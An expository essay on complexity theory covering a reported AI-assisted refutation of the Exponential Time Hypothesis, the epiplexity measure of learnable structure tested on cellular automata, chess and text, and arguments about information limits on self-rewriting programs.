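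The models started with much more than the definition of 3-SAT, since their training drew on human writing. Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, in a search that took 14 million tokens of output and had no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the resulting paper has 92 references. Several cite earlier research on networks of tables like those in the algorithm, including a study by Per Austrin, Petteri Kaski and Kaie Kubjas of how fast one can evaluate them. Others are about octonions, an eight-dimensional number system from the nineteenth century, and the construction uses a related identity about sums of eight squares.

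The algorithm also relies on sparsification, which splits a formula with many clauses into many formulas with few clauses each. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane developed this technique in their work on the complexity of satisfiability. A reference list shows which works the finished argument builds on, but not which of them the model drew on during its search. The refutation is still evidence that long computation can derive new results from existing knowledge, though not that a program could have derived them from the definition alone.

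The first results also needed more work before people could understand them. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". 许 reports that OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to understand and check the refutation, and that he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves. They worked without pay or confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo said the first version was completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one before publication.

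Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who had both worked on the hardness of K^t, published an 18-page elementary proof. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own, but that ChatGPT was "invaluable in exploring definitions and proof approaches". These later proofs reached the same answer but took much less work for a reader to follow.

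### Which assumptions survive

Researchers had used ETH and SETH to show that many other problems are hard. Those proofs no longer support their conclusions, though the conclusions may still be true. The new algorithms give a faster method for some problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Vertex Cover and Independent Set, two standard problems about graphs, among those that now have subexponential algorithms. The paper reports no known consequence of this kind for several problems whose solutions have to form a connected network, because the obvious way of writing connectedness as a formula takes too many variables. Fortnow points out that the new algorithms don't speed up the Traveling Salesman problem or Subset Sum either, for the same reason.

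Much of the theory built on ETH survives in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It holds that no algorithm can decide formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms do not refute this hypothesis, because their exponent grows faster than any fixed power of n below 1. For example, ETH implied that colouring a graph of n vertices with three colours could not take 2^(o(n)) steps, and the older hypothesis still rules out 2^(n^0.99).

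The effects on the theorems about depth are inferred by comparing their assumptions with what the new algorithms do. The counting theorem, the theorem about shallow solutions and the average-case theorem need no unproved assumption, so they are unaffected. The slow growth law, the converse about shallow solutions and the rule for computations in stages assume that some problems can be solved in 2^n steps but not with much less memory. The refutation does not contradict this assumption. Programs could already solve 3-SAT with little memory, by trying one assignment after another and reusing the same space. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not show that every problem solvable in 2^n steps can be solved with that little memory.

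The same reasoning applies to Liu and Pass's assumption, in their second paper on boundary cases, that some problem solvable in exponential time requires circuits of exponential size. 3-SAT can no longer be that problem, but a harder one may be.

One-way functions may also still exist. To invert a function with a 3-SAT algorithm, we write its calculation as a formula with about one variable per elementary operation. If the function takes n² operations on an n-bit input, the formula has about n² variables, and the new algorithms are slower than trying all 2^n inputs. They help only if the number of operations grows in proportion to n or barely faster. Such a function can no longer require 2^(cn) steps to invert, for any constant c > 0. But a one-way function only has to be hard to invert in polynomial time, and the new algorithms take far longer than that.

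The refutation does seem to improve on brute force for one version of K^t. Fortnow reports an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux about machines that guess a solution and check it within T steps. An ordinary machine can do the same work in

2^(O(T (log log T)^3 / √(log T)))

steps. To decide whether K^t(x) is at most s, a guessing machine can guess a program of s bits, run it for t steps and compare the output with x. If the time limit t is proportional to n, so is T, and an ordinary machine can compute K^t in 2^(o(n)) steps instead of about 2^n. Fortnow does not mention K^t, so this too is an inference. For a limit of n² steps the method is slower than brute force. Even for a limit of 2n steps, which the theorem of Liu and Pass covers, the saving is much too small to make K^t easy to compute in the sense that would rule out one-way functions.

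## Cellular automata: epiplexity, a measure of learnable structure

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once according to a fixed rule. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and the values of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Stephen Wolfram, who studied these automata in the 1980s, numbered the rules from 0 to 255.

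Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. Under rule 54, a cell flips whenever at least one of its neighbours is a 1. Under rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's value if the cell itself and its right neighbour are both 0, and the opposite of that value otherwise. The three rules are about equally simple, but they behave very differently. Rule 15 only shifts the row and swaps its 0s and 1s, while rule 30 soon produces what looks like noise. Rule 54 produces a regular background crossed by small moving patterns, called gliders, that collide and change each other.

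Given the starting row, a short and fast program computes any later row under any of the rules. Kolmogorov complexity and K^t are therefore low in all three cases, and neither distinguishes the noise of rule 30 from the gliders of rule 54. Epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues introduced in 2026, is meant to do so. It measures how much structure, in bits, an observer with limited computing time can learn from data, separately from the bits that the observer cannot predict.

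### Structure and noise without a time limit

Moshe Koppel proposed a similar separation in 1988, but without a time limit. His measure, sophistication, splits a short description of a string into a program, which captures the structure, and the data from which the program prints that particular string. If someone tosses a coin a million times and writes each result twice, the shortest description of the resulting string is about a million bits long, but nearly all of it is data, because the program only doubles each bit. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest program that, together with its data, is at most c bits longer than K(x).

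The program must halt on all possible data. Without this condition, a universal interpreter could serve as the program for every string, with the string's shortest program as its data, and every string would have the same low sophistication. The interpreter fails the condition because some programs given to it as data run forever.

A row of zeros and a record of coin tosses both have low sophistication. A highly sophisticated string would need a long program even if all its noise were supplied separately as data. A diagonal argument proves that such strings exist, but Finzi and colleagues explain why nobody can prove that a particular string is one. A program can contain the whole description of a string x and ignore its data, so the sophistication of x cannot exceed its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), by more than a constant. A proof that the sophistication of x is above L would therefore also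 prove that K(x) is above about L. Chaitin's theorem rules out such proofs when L is above a limit, which is at most a few thousand bits on typical machines.

A measure that allows unlimited computing time also leaves out structure that most people would recognize. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* (2025) gives the example of all the theorems that the proof language Lean can check. A short program can generate them by going through every possible text and keeping those that Lean accepts, so by this standard mathematics has almost no structure. A program that had to predict theorems quickly would need to be longer, because it would have to contain the patterns that recur most often in mathematics.

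Simply replacing K with K^t in Koppel's definition fails because every string again has the same low sophistication. An interpreter with a timer halts on all data, so it now qualifies as the program, and its data can be the shortest fast program for x.

### The shortest description within a time limit

Epiplexity describes a source of data instead of a single string. A model P of the source must be able to generate a sample within T steps, and to calculate the probability of any given dataset within the same limit. The second requirement excludes the interpreter with a timer. It could generate samples quickly from coin tosses, but calculating a sample's probability would generally mean trying all the programs that might print it.

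Let X be a random dataset from the source, and let P* be the model that minimizes

|P| + the average of log 1/P(X)

among all models that run within time T. The first term is the length of the model in bits. The second is the number of bits needed, on average, to encode the data with the model's help, since an outcome with a predicted probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the first term for P*, and the time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the second.

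Suppose that only four models matter for a dataset of a million bits.

| Model | Length in bits | Bits to encode the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Simple patterns | 2,000 | 800,000 | 802,000 |
| Detailed patterns | 50,000 | 700,000 | 750,000 |
| Very detailed patterns | 300,000 | 690,000 | 990,000 |

If all four models are fast enough, the third gives the lowest total, so S_T is 50,000 bits and H_T is 700,000. If the time limit excludes the third and fourth, the second gives the lowest total, and S_T falls to 2,000 bits. A longer time limit can never raise the total, but it can raise or lower S_T, because the new best model may be longer or shorter than the previous one.

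Epiplexity also depends on the amount of data. With a hundred times as much data from the same source, encoding the data would take a million fewer bits with the fourth model than with the third, while describing the model would take only 250,000 more. The fourth model would then be the best, and S_T would be 300,000 bits.

### Estimating the length of a trained network

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how many bits it takes to describe each trained network. They do this by describing the training process, because listing the weights would give far too high a figure. A network has just as many weights before it has learned anything.

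In their simpler method, prequential coding, a hypothetical sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender uses its network's predictions to encode the next token (such as a cell, character or pixel). Both then train their networks on that token before moving to the next. At the end, the receiver has the whole training set and the same trained network as the sender. The total number of bits sent is the area under the loss curve, where the loss is the number of bits needed to encode each token. Subtracting the bits needed to encode the same data with the trained network leaves an estimate of the bits needed to describe the trained network alone. This is the area between the loss curve and its final level.

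Suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3 over the first million tokens and then stays there. The area between the curve and its final level is a million bits, so the network has absorbed about a million bits of structure. On coin tosses the loss never falls, so the estimate is zero. On a simple repeating pattern the loss drops to almost nothing within a few thousand tokens, so the estimate is small.

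This method needs only the record of an ordinary training run, but it is not rigorous. Subtracting one code length from another relies on symmetry of information, which probably fails under time limits, as the example of a number and its prime factors showed. Both code lengths are also upper limits on the true complexities, so their difference may be above or below the true value. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, add that the estimate comes with no method for compressing the network to that size and recovering it.

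Their own method does. A teacher network trains on real data, and a student network generates candidates for its own training data. At each step, the teacher selects one candidate and the student trains on it. The selection is made so that the chosen examples follow the teacher's distribution. A receiver with the same student and the same pseudorandom numbers can generate the same candidates, so the sender only has to send the selected candidate's number.

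This number takes about as many bits as the divergence between the two networks, which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the teacher's samples with the student's predictions instead of the teacher's own. If the divergence is 10 bits, the sender searches about 2^10 candidates, and the selected candidate's number takes about 10 bits plus a small overhead. If the networks agree, the sender can use the first candidate. Adding up the divergences over the training run gives the length of the student's description.

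Finding this length doesn't require sending anything or searching through candidates, because the student can train directly on samples from the teacher. Qiu and colleagues report that this takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training and twice the memory. Finzi and colleagues found it 2 to 10 times slower than the simpler method, depending on batch size, sequence length and how efficiently the teacher generates its samples. The simpler method usually gives estimates several times higher, but the two methods mostly ranked the datasets similarly in the four groups that Finzi and colleagues compared.

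Even the rigorous method does not bound S_T, because it gives a valid description of only one network, whereas S_T is the length of the best model among all programs. A better model can be longer or shorter than the one it replaces, as the four models in the table show. The number of weights is also a poor guide. Qiu and colleagues found that the larger of two networks with the same loss can have a much shorter description.

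### Three rules, three kinds of data

In the main experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps from its starting state. They first ran each random row for 1,000 steps so that the starting states were typical of the rule. The networks ranged from one layer of width 16 to nine layers of width 512. The estimates are for 100 million tokens of output.

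For rule 15, H_T and S_T are both low. If the ends of the row join to form a ring, 48 steps move the pattern 48 cells to the right and invert it an even number of times, so the output is a shifted copy of the input. The networks learned this quickly. For rule 30, their loss did not fall, which gives a maximal H_T and almost no S_T. For rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly during training. H_T is between its values for the other two rules, and S_T is much higher than for either.

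These results describe what such networks can learn, but the formal definition allows every program within the time limit. An ordinary program can apply any of the rules step by step. For 100 million output cells, that takes 48 × 100 million = 4.8 billion cell updates, or a few seconds on a laptop. Even the smallest network needs far more arithmetic to process the same data. The program is also very short and makes no errors, so under the formal definition S_T and H_T should both be close to zero for all three rules.

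Finzi and colleagues list the fixed type of network among their sources of error, but expect that such errors rarely change a comparison between datasets. In this experiment, however, allowing all programs would remove the differences. They also mention that the definition can be restricted to a particular class of models. Under that restricted definition, the experiment shows that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can have very different amounts to learn from three equally simple rules.

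Some evidence suggests that this difference matters. In 2024 Shiyang Zhang and co-authors trained language models on the output of cellular automata and then on other tasks. Models trained on complex rules in the same class as rule 54 tended to do best.

### What the theorems prove

The clearest theorem concerns pseudorandom generators. Suppose a generator stretches a seed of k bits to n bits, and no fast test can tell its output from coin tosses with an advantage of more than ε. Finzi and colleagues proved that, for every polynomial time limit,

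H_T > n − 2 − nε and S_T ≤ nε + c.

To see why, take any fast model and call a string t-compressible if the model can encode it in at most n − t bits. The model gives such a string a probability of at least 2^(−(n−t)). Since the probabilities add up to 1, there are at most 2^(n−t) of these strings, and coin tosses produce one with a probability of at most 2^(−t). Checking whether a string is t-compressible is a fast test, so the generator's output passes it with a probability of at most 2^(−t) + ε. Adding these probabilities for t = 1, 2, 3, … shows that the model saves at most about 1 + nε bits on average. A model that treats all strings as equally likely is always available, so S_T + H_T exceeds n by at most a constant, and the limit on S_T follows.

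For the megabyte from ChaCha20, n is eight million bits. If no test within the time bound had an advantage of more than one in a billion, nε would be 0.008, and almost all of the bits would count as noise and almost none as structure.

The seed has an H_T of only about 256 bits, so a deterministic program can raise H_T by nearly eight million bits. The data processing inequality and its counterpart for K rule out such an increase for an observer with unlimited time. But this theorem shows only that computation can create noise, not that it can create structure.

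Another result limits how much a transformation can add when a short, fast program can undo it. We can model the transformed data by undoing the transformation and then using the model of the original data. The total of S_T and H_T therefore grows by at most the length of the undoing program, plus a constant, if the new model gets the extra time it needs. Rule 15 is an example, since shifting the row back and inverting it undoes a step. Finzi and colleagues conclude that people who want informative synthetic data should avoid transformations this easy to reverse.

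There is only a weak lower bound on structure. If one-way functions exist, some sources of n-bit strings have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n. The proof uses a source with a secret m-bit key. The source outputs a random input along with the value that a pseudorandom function with that key assigns to it. There are too few programs of up to log m bits to model the source well for every possible key, so for at least one key the best model must be longer. With a million-bit key, this guarantees only about 20 bits of structure.

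The bound is far below the estimates for natural data. It also leaves open whether a small program can produce data with more structure than the program's own length, because any program that generates this source has to contain the key. The evidence that a small program can do this comes from experiments.

### Learning to fill in what the data leaves out

A novelist can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, but a reader can only predict the name by working it out from those clues. Finzi and colleagues take this example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and test the same idea with data that is simpler to generate than to predict.

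In one experiment, they ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid the first h cells of the starting row, with h between 0 and 5. The networks had to predict the final row from the remaining cells. Their loss eventually fell to h bits, the lowest possible value, but each additional hidden cell multiplied the computation needed to reach it. The networks behaved as if they were trying all 2^h ways to fill in the hidden cells and discarding those that conflicted with the part of the final row already revealed. Estimated epiplexity rose with h, although the program that generates the data only applies the rule and deletes h bits.

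Another experiment used random sequences made from eight symbols. A table gives the probability of each next symbol, given the current one. The networks saw all, part or none of this table, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols generated from it. When the whole table was visible, they only had to look up the probabilities. When it was all hidden, they had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence, which the program that generates the sequences never does. When part of it was hidden, they had to do both, and epiplexity was higher than in either of the other cases.

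Based on these results, Finzi and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the epiplexity of a program's output can exceed the program's length by an arbitrarily large amount, even if the model has more time than the program took. The rule 30 experiment is limited evidence for this, because an ordinary program that tries at most 32 ways to fill a gap is also short and fast. The conjecture requires cases where trying every possibility takes too long but a long list of special methods still works.

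### Structure that disappears with more computing time

Brute force did become the better solution in an experiment with rule 54. Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the row after 64 steps directly with networks that also wrote out every fourth row along the way. With little computation, the direct networks were better, and their epiplexity rose as computation increased, presumably because they learned to recognize more gliders and collisions. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step networks suddenly gave a shorter total description. Epiplexity fell sharply there, probably because these networks had learned the short rule itself and now had enough computation to apply it.

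Writing out only two, four or eight rows gave no advantage over predicting the result directly. Writing out rows seems to help only when each stage is short enough for the network to learn a much simpler calculation.

The gliders are therefore structure that an observer needs to learn only if it lacks the compute to run the full simulation. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, describes a similar effect. A risk model can learn a great deal from simulated crises if it has to work out how they arise, but the epiplexity of the same data can fall sharply once the model receives the simulator's code. The rule 54 experiment suggests that this should happen only if the model also has enough time to run the code.

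Limited computation can sometimes recover only a shape. The Lorenz equations, a simplified model of moving air, are chaotic, so tiny differences between two starting points grow until the paths are unrelated. At a given numerical precision, about 1.44 bits of the starting position become useless in each Lyapunov time, the time in which small differences grow by a factor of about 2.7. Finzi and colleagues gave a network the starting position to 10 bits in each of three dimensions and asked for the position 30 Lyapunov times later. By then about 43 bits are lost, more than the 30 bits the network received.

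The network did almost exactly as well without the starting position. It still learned the butterfly-shaped region where the system ends up, a shape that isn't apparent from the equations. Most of chaos theory dates from after the invention of the computer, because such shapes are hard to find without long simulations.

### The same chess games in two orders

Epiplexity can also depend on the order of the data. Finzi and colleagues proved that H_T can depend on order, using a one-way function that gives each input a different output. Predicting the output first and then the input leaves more unpredictable bits than the opposite order, and the difference exceeds any fixed multiple of log n as n grows.

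To test the effect of order on real data, they used chess games from Lichess. One version of the data listed the moves and then the final position, and the other put the position first. Working out the final position only requires applying each move in turn, but working backwards means guessing how the position arose. They trained networks with 1 million to 160 million weights on about 5 billion tokens. The order made no difference with little computation, but with more, both H_T and S_T were higher when the position came first.

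They then trained 10-million-weight networks of both kinds on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. Both kinds did about equally well on difficult chess puzzles. The other task was to sort positions into nine classes by a chess engine's rating, and the networks trained on the harder order were clearly more accurate at it.

Finzi and colleagues attribute this to a better understanding of the board, but the advantage may come from a similarity between the training data and the sorting task rather than from more structure. The examples in the sorting task also begin with a position, so the networks that did better had already practised making predictions from one, while the others had seen positions only at the end of a record. The puzzles, which consist of move sequences, showed no advantage. Finzi and colleagues also warn that higher epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any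 particular task, because the measure counts structure regardless of what it is about.

### Text and images

Language models can use what they learn from text in tasks as different as proving theorems and controlling robots, while training on images has not brought equally broad abilities. Finzi and colleagues looked for an explanation by comparing 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, with a budget of 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least, although images contained the most total information. More than 99% of the information in the images was noise, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels. Structure was a small part of the total for all three kinds of data.

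They extended the comparison to a trillion tokens and 10^25 operations, about the training budget of the 70-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3, by using published scaling laws. These formulas predict how a network's loss falls as the network and its training data grow. Suppose the part of the loss that more data can remove is (D_0/D)^β after D tokens. The area between the loss curve and its final level is then

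β/(1 − β) × D_0^β × D^(1−β).

This is also the limit that estimated epiplexity approaches for a dataset of D tokens when computation is unlimited. For text, the fitted values are β = 0.285 and D_0 = 1.49 billion, and the formula gives about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes, for a trillion tokens. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, β = 0.399 and D_0 = 1.95 million, which gives only about 5 billion bits for the same number of tokens. The loss on text falls more slowly and for longer, so the network learns more before the loss levels off. Doubling the amount of text raises the estimate by about 64%, far more than the logarithmic bound guarantees.

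These figures depend on how the data is prepared. When a separate network first converted the images into a smaller set of learned codes, their estimated epiplexity rose considerably, probably because the codes left out pixel detail, so the model mainly learned larger features. Even then, text still had the highest estimate. Qiu and colleagues also found more learnable structure in text than in images, but this is not independent confirmation, because the two teams overlap and use closely related methods.

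### Choosing training data by its epiplexity

If structure learned from one dataset is useful elsewhere, developers should be able to improve a model by choosing data with high epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues found indirect support for this in Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), an existing method that favours the parts of a dataset where the loss is falling fastest. In earlier experiments, ADO had improved the results of 1.3-billion-parameter models on a set of language tasks. They estimated that the data ADO selected also had higher epiplexity than a random selection.

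*Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither estimator naturally provides a per-batch signal that takes little compute and can guide training directly. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) introduces EpiSelect, a method that uses a substitute signal. EpiSelect repeatedly fits scaling laws to the losses on each part of the dataset, predicts the epiplexity that more tokens from each part would add, and takes more data from the parts with the highest predictions.

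They first tested the underlying idea, which they say had been largely untested. They trained five small models, each on a different part of the Pile, a collection of training text. The parts were scientific papers from two archives, computer code, Wikipedia and general web pages. The correlation between estimated epiplexity and the models' average score on seven language tasks was 0.88. With only five models, this is barely significant (p = 0.05). Differences in subject matter could also produce such a correlation, because some of these sources are closer to the tasks than others.

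Su and colleagues then found that a model trained only on the largest part of the Pile, the web pages, did better than one trained on ADO's selection. This makes the Pile a poor test of selection methods and weakens the earlier evidence from ADO. The researchers switched to the Common Pile, a more balanced collection with 30 parts, and trained each model on 15 billion tokens.

| Average accuracy on ten tasks | No selection | ADO | EpiSelect |
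|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

Each average comes from three training runs, with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points. At the smaller size, EpiSelect and ADO are effectively tied. At the larger size, EpiSelect leads by half a point and has the best or equal best score on nine of the ten tasks. EpiSelect gains about one point over no selection at both sizes, and ADO, which was not designed with epiplexity in mind, achieves more than half of that gain. These models are very small by current standards, and Su and colleagues have not proved that maximizing their substitute also maximizes epiplexity.

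## A program that rewrites itself without outside input: does the information ceiling hold?

Methods such as EpiSelect choose among data that people have collected, but a program that rewrites itself without outside input can only use what it can compute from its own code. The information ceiling is the claim that such a program can gain almost no information, and therefore almost no ability. The limit on information follows from a short calculation, but the inference from information to ability is much less certain.

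### What n steps can add

Let p_0 be a program that rewrites its own code without input or random numbers, and let p_n be its code after n steps. The original program and the number n determine p_n, because anyone can run p_0 for n steps and print the result. By the inequality for K(f(x)),

K(p_n) ≤ K(p_0) + K(n) + c.

Writing down the number of steps n takes about log n + 2 log log n bits, which is 60 + 12 = 72 bits for n near 2^60. A computer that performs a billion steps a second needs more than 36 years to run that many. If the program started with a complexity of ten million bits, it ends with at most 10,000,072 bits plus a constant. Doubling the running time raises the limit by about one bit.

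Counting gives the same result. In 2^60 steps the program passes through at most 2^60 versions of itself, so about 60 bits are enough to identify any of them. The limit therefore also applies to K(p_n|p_0), the information in the successor that the original lacked. Most programs are not among those versions, even if they are much simpler than p_0.

An early version of the argument was slightly too strong. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, Mahoney (2008) listed arguments for and against recursive self-improvement. One argument against it was that no machine can output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. Peter de Blanc replied with a counterexample. Suppose a machine prints a copy of itself with only the model number changed, from 1 to 2, and each copy does the same with the next number. The series never ends, but only finitely many machines are as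 simple as the first, so some machine in the series must be more complex than the one that printed it. The complexity grows only as fast as the number of digits in the model number, which is the log n in the formula.

### Mahoney's model of self-improvement

Mahoney wanted to study improvement that uses only the information present at the start. In an exchange quoted in *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), he required the program to know its goal from the beginning and to be able to test its own progress. He therefore excluded machine learning, human education and biological evolution.

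Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* describes a model in which a goal is a function that assigns a score to every output. A program has this goal if its score keeps rising, with no maximum, as it gets more running time. Roughly, a program Q improves on P if Q also has the goal, gets a higher score than P in the same time and keeps its lead. A program is recursively self-improving if it prints a successor that improves on it, and each successor does the same forever. Mahoney's proof that complexity grows no faster than log n applies to this series of programs.

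The proof is sound, but the model also allows sequences of programs whose scores grow without limit. Let the goal be to print large numbers, and let program P_i print i × t when it has t steps. When asked for a successor, P_i prints P_(i+1). Except when t is very small, each program beats the one before it, although the programs differ only in the number i. The score can therefore rise quickly while complexity grows slowly, without the program having learned anything. Mahoney called the self-improving program he wrote for his paper "rather trivial".

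Denis objected that self-rewriting is an illusion, because there is no fundamental distinction between a program and its data on a universal computer. Mahoney agreed that under his definitions a program that rewrites itself is no different from an ordinary program with a goal. If so, the argument about self-rewriting is about how much a program can gain by running longer.

### A better predictor need not be more complex

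The Twitter user atroyn offered a more direct argument, which the blog post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes almost in full. Atroyn defines intelligence as the ability to predict the world correctly. To predict more of the world, a program has to express more of the world's complexity, so a more intelligent program must have a higher Kolmogorov complexity. Since a program can't print a program more complex than itself, it can't print a more intelligent one.

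The argument works best if the original program is already the shortest one that reaches its level of accuracy. A better predictor also reaches that level, so it cannot be shorter. If the better predictor must be more than a few dozen bits longer, the original cannot produce it in any realistic time. Some commenters on the post thought atroyn had this case in mind.

But a starting program written by people is very unlikely to be the shortest of its kind. One commenter imagines two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The worse one stores a hundred measured positions, at 40 bits each for a total of 4,000 bits, and draws straight lines between them. The better one uses a short formula to calculate a parabola from five numbers, which give the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity. A program that starts with the measurements can find the parabola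 by itself, and its successor will be simpler and more accurate.

Errors can also make a program complex. A program that contains several megabytes of false data may need several megabytes to describe, and deleting the data improves it. The blog post makes the same point about reasoning in general. An ideal reasoner has a short definition, while a flawed one can make so many specific kinds of mistakes that describing them all takes a very long program.

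### Faster is also better

Yampolskiy gives another proof that self-improvement is impossible, without mentioning bits. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, rewrites itself, and then solves it. The rewriting was part of the program's own computation, so the original program could solve the problem, which contradicts the assumption. Mahoney's list includes an informal version, that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent "would already be that smart".

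This proof uses "can solve" to mean both solving with unlimited time and solving within a time limit. With unlimited time, the original program can do whatever its successor does by first building the successor. But if the original takes a year to solve a problem and the successor takes a second, only the successor can give an answer today. The same proof would show that a student who can't yet solve a problem gains nothing from thinking about it for a week.

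McCabe (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, accepted de Blanc's counterexample but thought that Kolmogorov complexity was the wrong quantity to discuss. A billion identical computers can do far more work than one, but they are hardly more complex, because "a billion copies" takes few bits to write.

There are also limits to how much faster a program can make itself. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* describes an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, working on its own code. It might become 20% more efficient the first time and 3% the second, and after a few more rounds it would stop improving. Such a compiler only removes waste from the existing method, and a new method can save much more time. Replacing the slow series for pi with a modern one turns an infeasible calculation into one that takes seconds, though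 the two programs print the same digits and may be almost equally long.

### A civilization in 400 bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* uses a thought experiment to argue against inferring a program's ability from its complexity in bits. A 400-bit program with unlimited memory simulates an entire universe, where life evolves and, over trillions of years, forms a civilization that spans many galaxies. However much its scientists discover, the Kolmogorov complexity of the simulated universe never exceeds about 400 bits, plus the few needed to specify the time. A single inhabitant has a far higher complexity than the whole civilization, because describing that one mind also means specifying where it is.

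Yudkowsky also takes up a more technical argument, based on the halting problem, that a program needs outside input to solve more problems. A program that correctly decides whether every program of up to N bits halts must itself have a complexity of at least about N bits, so solving more problems seems to require added complexity from outside. But the theorem only makes this complexity necessary, and the argument treats it as sufficient. Given enough time, a program that contains the first 500 bits of Omega can settle the halting problem for all programs of up to 500 bits, while an equally complex program that contains 500 coin tosses can settle almost nothing.

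Yudkowsky also doesn't think that looking at the world would help much with mathematics. With unlimited memory, a closed program could write out every experience it might have had, along with its own reaction to each. This is true, but only given unlimited time. A proof that fits into a million bits is one of 2^1,000,000 strings of that length. A program that receives the proof can check it quickly, but one that has to search through all the strings will never reach it. A mathematics book from outside is therefore valuable to any real program, even if the program could in principle have derived everything in it.

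Yudkowsky does accept one limit, that a mind without outside input should not become better at mathematics than an unimaginably large civilization could. For instance, it should never find the longest running time among 100-state machines that halt. His thought experiment refutes the claim that few bits must mean little ability, but he acknowledges that it shows little about a program on an ordinary computer.

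### What no successor can know

Suppose someone tosses a coin a hundred times and hides the results. Any program we write beforehand has a 2^(−100) probability of printing them correctly. Rewriting the program for a million years doesn't change this, because nothing in its code depends on how the coin fell. The same is true of any fact the program has no evidence about, such as a stranger's randomly chosen password. The ceiling holds without exception for such facts, and they include much of what people know. Mahoney estimates that a human brain can learn about 10^9 bits, while the genes that produce it contain only about 10^7 bits.

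A theorem also ties one kind of ability, prediction, directly to complexity. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that see the beginning of an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next bit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have complexity at least n minus a constant.

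The proof takes any predictor p and builds a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what p predicts from the bits so far, so p is wrong every time. A program for the sequence only has to contain p and an instruction to reverse its predictions, so the sequence is at most a constant more complex than p. If p can learn all sequences of complexity up to n, this sequence's complexity must exceed n, which means p's own complexity must be at least about n.

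Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough. It stores h, the number of programs of up to n bits that print infinite sequences. To predict the next bit, it runs all programs of up to n bits until h of them have printed a bit at that position, then copies the bit from one whose earlier output matches the sequence so far. For n = 1,000, storing h takes about 1,021 bits.

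For a self-rewriting program that starts with ten million bits, the theorem means that 2^60 steps can raise this n by at most about 72 above the limit set by those ten million bits. No practical program comes near that limit, because no program can work out h for every n. The theorem restricts only programs that must learn every sequence up to a given complexity, so a particular predictor can still learn some sequences far more complex than itself. For example, one that always predicts 0 will learn a sequence of a million coin tosses followed by zeros forever.

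Legg notes that similar results hold for measures of complexity that include time. But a predictor can use extra time to make up for having fewer bits when the sequences come from fast programs. Suppose we only want to learn sequences that some program of up to n bits prints at a rate of at most t steps per bit. A predictor can run all those programs side by side, drop any that disagrees with the sequence or falls behind, and use the next bit from the first one left as its prediction. It contains only n, t and a fixed routine, so it is very short. It needs about 2^n × t steps for each prediction, and the sequence it fails to predict takes too long to compute to be one of those we want to learn.

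### Universal search and its constant

Levin's universal search trades time for bits in the same way to solve any problem whose answers a program can check. Levin recalls that Kolmogorov's definition of complexity excited him, and that he noticed a similar construction gives every search problem an algorithm that is optimal up to a constant factor.

The search proceeds in rounds. In round k, each program of ℓ bits, for ℓ up to k, runs for 2^(k−ℓ) steps, and the search checks whatever it prints. Because programs mark their own end, these running times add up to at most 2^k steps. A solver that is ℓ bits long and needs T steps will finish in the first round where 2^(k−ℓ) is at least T. All the rounds up to that point take about

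2^ℓ × T

steps, give or take a small factor. *Searching for Bobby Fisher* adds the time for checking the answer to T.

The factor 2^ℓ depends on the solver but not on the size of the problem, so no solver can beat universal search by more than a constant factor. Universal search is itself a short program. If constant factors didn't matter, a program that began with universal search could gain nothing by rewriting itself, at least on problems with checkable answers.

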